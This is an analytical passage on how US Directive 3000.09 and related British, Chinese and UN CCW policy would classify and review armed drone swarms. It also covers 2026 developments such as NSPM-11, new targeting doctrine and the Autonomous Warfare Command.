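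A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator selects, time its shots and guide itself. A swarm could therefore divide up the targets and plan every route and still count as semi-autonomous.

### Approving a class of targets

A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The directive's glossary expressly excludes general classes of targets and types of target, such as one model of tank.

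By that definition, a swarm with approval to attack "rocket launchers in this valley before noon" is an autonomous weapon system. The valley and the deadline narrow the class of targets, but the operator hasn't selected any particular launchers and may not know whether there are any. If the operator instead saw a column of six launchers and ordered the swarm to attack that column, the swarm would be semi-autonomous, even if no person decided which drone attacked which launcher. It would have to ignore a seventh launcher elsewhere in the valley.

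The table shows how the directive applies to several armed swarms. "Senior review" means approval by top Pentagon officials, and "supervised" means an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

| What the operator approves | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Three particular vehicles, one for each drone | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
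| Any rocket launcher in a valley, unsupervised | Autonomous | Yes |
| Any rocket launcher in a valley, supervised | Autonomous | Yes |
| Interception of any drone in a mass attack on a crewed ship, supervised | Autonomous | No |
| Interception of any drone in a mass attack on a crewed ship, unsupervised | Autonomous | Yes |
| Lethal force against any armed person approaching a base, supervised | Autonomous | Yes |

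Auterion's three drones would probably belong in the first row, because their operator assigned the objectives. Lockheed Martin's interceptors are harder to classify. If the operator allows them to attack one approaching formation of drones, that formation could count as a specific target group. If they may attack whatever enters an area, they are autonomous, although the exemption for defence might still apply.

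Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same review as an autonomous one, unless it is exempt. This matters for software like Scaleout's, which can report a target on one flight and attack on its own on the next. A commander couldn't turn an approved semi-autonomous swarm into one that hunts for launchers just by changing a setting.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

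The directive is best known for requiring that weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping that ambiguity when it revised the 2012 version.

The requirement doesn't oblige a person to approve each target. An officer who understands the swarm, has studied the valley and chooses a short deadline could arguably exercise enough judgement before launch. The War on the Rocks article argues that this approach is better than talking about a "loop", because that term falsely implies that people continuously oversee weapons in combat, which they don't do even with existing conventional ones. This account fits a missile with a short flight, but it is less reassuring for a swarm that searches for hours, because the officer makes the judgement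 before anyone knows what the swarm will find.

Some of the directive's narrower rules are more practical. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. A swarm that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. The operator's screen must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform itself.

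The directive doesn't mention swarms, but it requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". It doesn't specify how many robots a test must include or how much evidence is enough.

### Who reviews a weapon

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces put it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are part of both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

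Reviewers check, among other things, whether the weapon's design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has had a legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
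2. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets, not people.
3. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for design, testing and legal review. The third exemption could allow armed drones guarding a search swarm to shoot down approaching drones under an operator's supervision, even though the three officials had never reviewed the weapon. If the enemy had a similar arrangement, the clash of two defensive swarms that Altmann and Sauer worry about could involve only exempt weapons.

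The directive requires a new review after a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, but it doesn't list a change in the number of robots. The Pentagon could decide that going from ten drones to 500 amounts to a new mission or algorithm, but the directive doesn't clearly require it to. A group's behaviour can change with its size, as it did in the simulations by Balázs and colleagues.

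In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a new provision on notifying Congress of these waivers. A waiver doesn't suspend the law of armed conflict or the directive's other requirements.

### What Pentagon projects do in practice

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its separate guidelines for responsible AI. The GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, out of more than 300, that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance.

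According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of ten officials reported that their project's requirements didn't align with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

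The review's sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and it wasn't specifically about autonomous weapons. But Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons that need senior review to have a monitoring system before they enter service, and it relies on the Pentagon's AI principles. If a swarm's developers don't know who will watch for changes in its behaviour, its approval could depend on test results that no longer match how it behaves.

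### The version in force in December 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. No new version had appeared publicly by 4 December, so the January 2023 version presumably still applies. However, the Pentagon could have replaced it without publishing the new version, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change.

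The memorandum gives little indication of how the directive will change. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It also calls for the new directive to respect the chain of command. It omits the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not direct the Pentagon to delete it. After the first update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year.

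Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was long enough. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons, because the United States could lose access to bases in other countries after an accident.

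Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change, and that it made sense to adapt the policy as technology changed. Others want clearer definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions instead of replacing them. A useful update for swarms would specify whether a larger group needs a new review.

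Congress could also put some of the policy into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS, but the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but repeating the undefined phrase would leave the disagreement over its meaning unresolved.

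Suppliers can also set limits, though the customer may object. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

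### AI that acts first

In April 2026 the US military approved new doctrine on how it chooses targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes a move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

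Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine and the official's statement don't strictly contradict each other, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. But the Pentagon didn't explain which decisions count as critical. If choosing the valley is critical and choosing the launcher isn't, a swarm could attack a launcher that no one had approved while a human was still officially in the loop.

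Another official went further and told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human intervention and sets out how officials can approve them.

Monitoring also becomes harder as a swarm attacks faster. If a swarm starts an attack every five seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to judge whether to stop each one, that person can examine only a quarter of the attacks. Four people could examine them all, but they could stop an attack in time only if at least 20 seconds passed between the swarm's decision and the explosion.

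The doctrine acknowledges some of these problems. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them, so most of that guidance will have to come from the overdue directive.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Project Agincourt is preparing the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

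Sources disagree on how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation in law. However, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create the command under an existing statute and then notify Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the four-star commander. The special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may also need new legislation.

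The Pentagon is planning for both possibilities. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with these deadlines:

- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the armed forces and tell them to set up careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** discuss the proposed purchasing powers with Congress.
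- **7 January 2027:** send the president a candidate for commander.
- **1 October 2027:** have the command ready for initial operations.

According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The command could then start work, but probably with less control over money and purchasing than Hegseth wants.

The new command could greatly increase the number of weapons awaiting review, because its purpose is to buy and field drones faster. It wouldn't change who may approve an attack. Under the current directive, the heads of existing combatant commands can use autonomous weapons only in the ways those weapons were tested and approved for. One Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. A command that buys a swarm, tests it and wants to use it soon would have a strong incentive to accept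 weak results, so the directive's independent checks would matter more.

### British and Chinese policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main statement on the subject, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits in advance. An officer who limited the weapon to one class of target, in one valley, before a deadline might meet this standard, depending on the context. Attacking missile launchers in a town would require a different level of involvement from attacking them in a desert.

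China's policy depends on a much narrower definition. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of the weapons it wanted governments to discuss. These weapons would be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout their task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China used these features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described "acceptable" ones as always under human control and said people must be able to suspend them at any time.

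Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, because it could attack their own soldiers and nobody could stop it. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still build swarms that choose their own targets. The table shows how the three countries' policies would apply to a swarm that hunts for rocket launchers.

| Country | Radio link working | Radio link jammed |
|---|---|---|
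| United States | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review, if the swarm can stay within its limits of time and area |
| Britain | Allowed if supervision or preset limits suit the context | Allowed if the preset limits alone suit the context |
| China | Acceptable if people keep control and can suspend it | Fails the test for acceptable weapons, but may not have all five unacceptable features |

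None of the three policies clearly forbids such a swarm. Each government can also change its policy without asking any other country, which is one reason many states want a treaty.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts prepares proposals, and the treaty's members then decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision.

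In September 2026 the expert group agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India. These elements fall short of a legal definition, and agreeing on them doesn't commit any country to a ban. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the group's report heavily watered down and blames both countries.

The members began a review conference on 16 November. Løvold reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Little of that proposal remained by the early hours of 21 November.

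| Stage | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
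| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The expert group now has two years to draw up the instrument. It can also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Governments have not yet agreed on what the instrument will prohibit or whether it will be binding.

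Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised negotiations of any kind. Løvold says the United States also gradually weakened the text and got the non-committal process it wanted. But he favours a treaty, and his account of the final night attributes specific objections to Russia but not to the United States, so it is stronger evidence of Russia's role in the last changes than of America's.

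Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how bad the result was. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't started negotiations on binding rules. It wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. It noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. That is about 84% of the UN's 193 members. But a General Assembly resolution can't compel states to negotiate, and in the CCW a single state can block a proposal.

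Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks failed to produce the bans they wanted. They no longer needed Russia's or America's consent, but neither country joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might discourage some armies from using them, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out, which could include those with the largest swarms.

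### What an instrument would have to settle for swarms

The decision in Geneva leaves the content of the instrument open and sets no rule for swarms. A draft that the expert group discussed in 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components. Under that wording, a swarm could count as a single weapon system.

Suppose the instrument allowed a weapon system to carry out at most five attacks before a person reviewed the results. A swarm of 100 drones could make five attacks if it counted as one system, or 500 if each drone counted separately.

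If governments adopted the Red Cross's proposal, they would also have to define "unpredictable". Nobody can predict every drone's route in a decentralised swarm, so a strict definition could prohibit nearly all armed swarms of this kind. A looser one might require a commander to predict only what the swarm will attack, where and when. That would have allowed the attack on the bridge, in which the swarm caused harm by approaching from a direction nobody had chosen. A workable rule would therefore have to cover any part of the swarm's behaviour that could change who gets hurt, including the direction of an attack.
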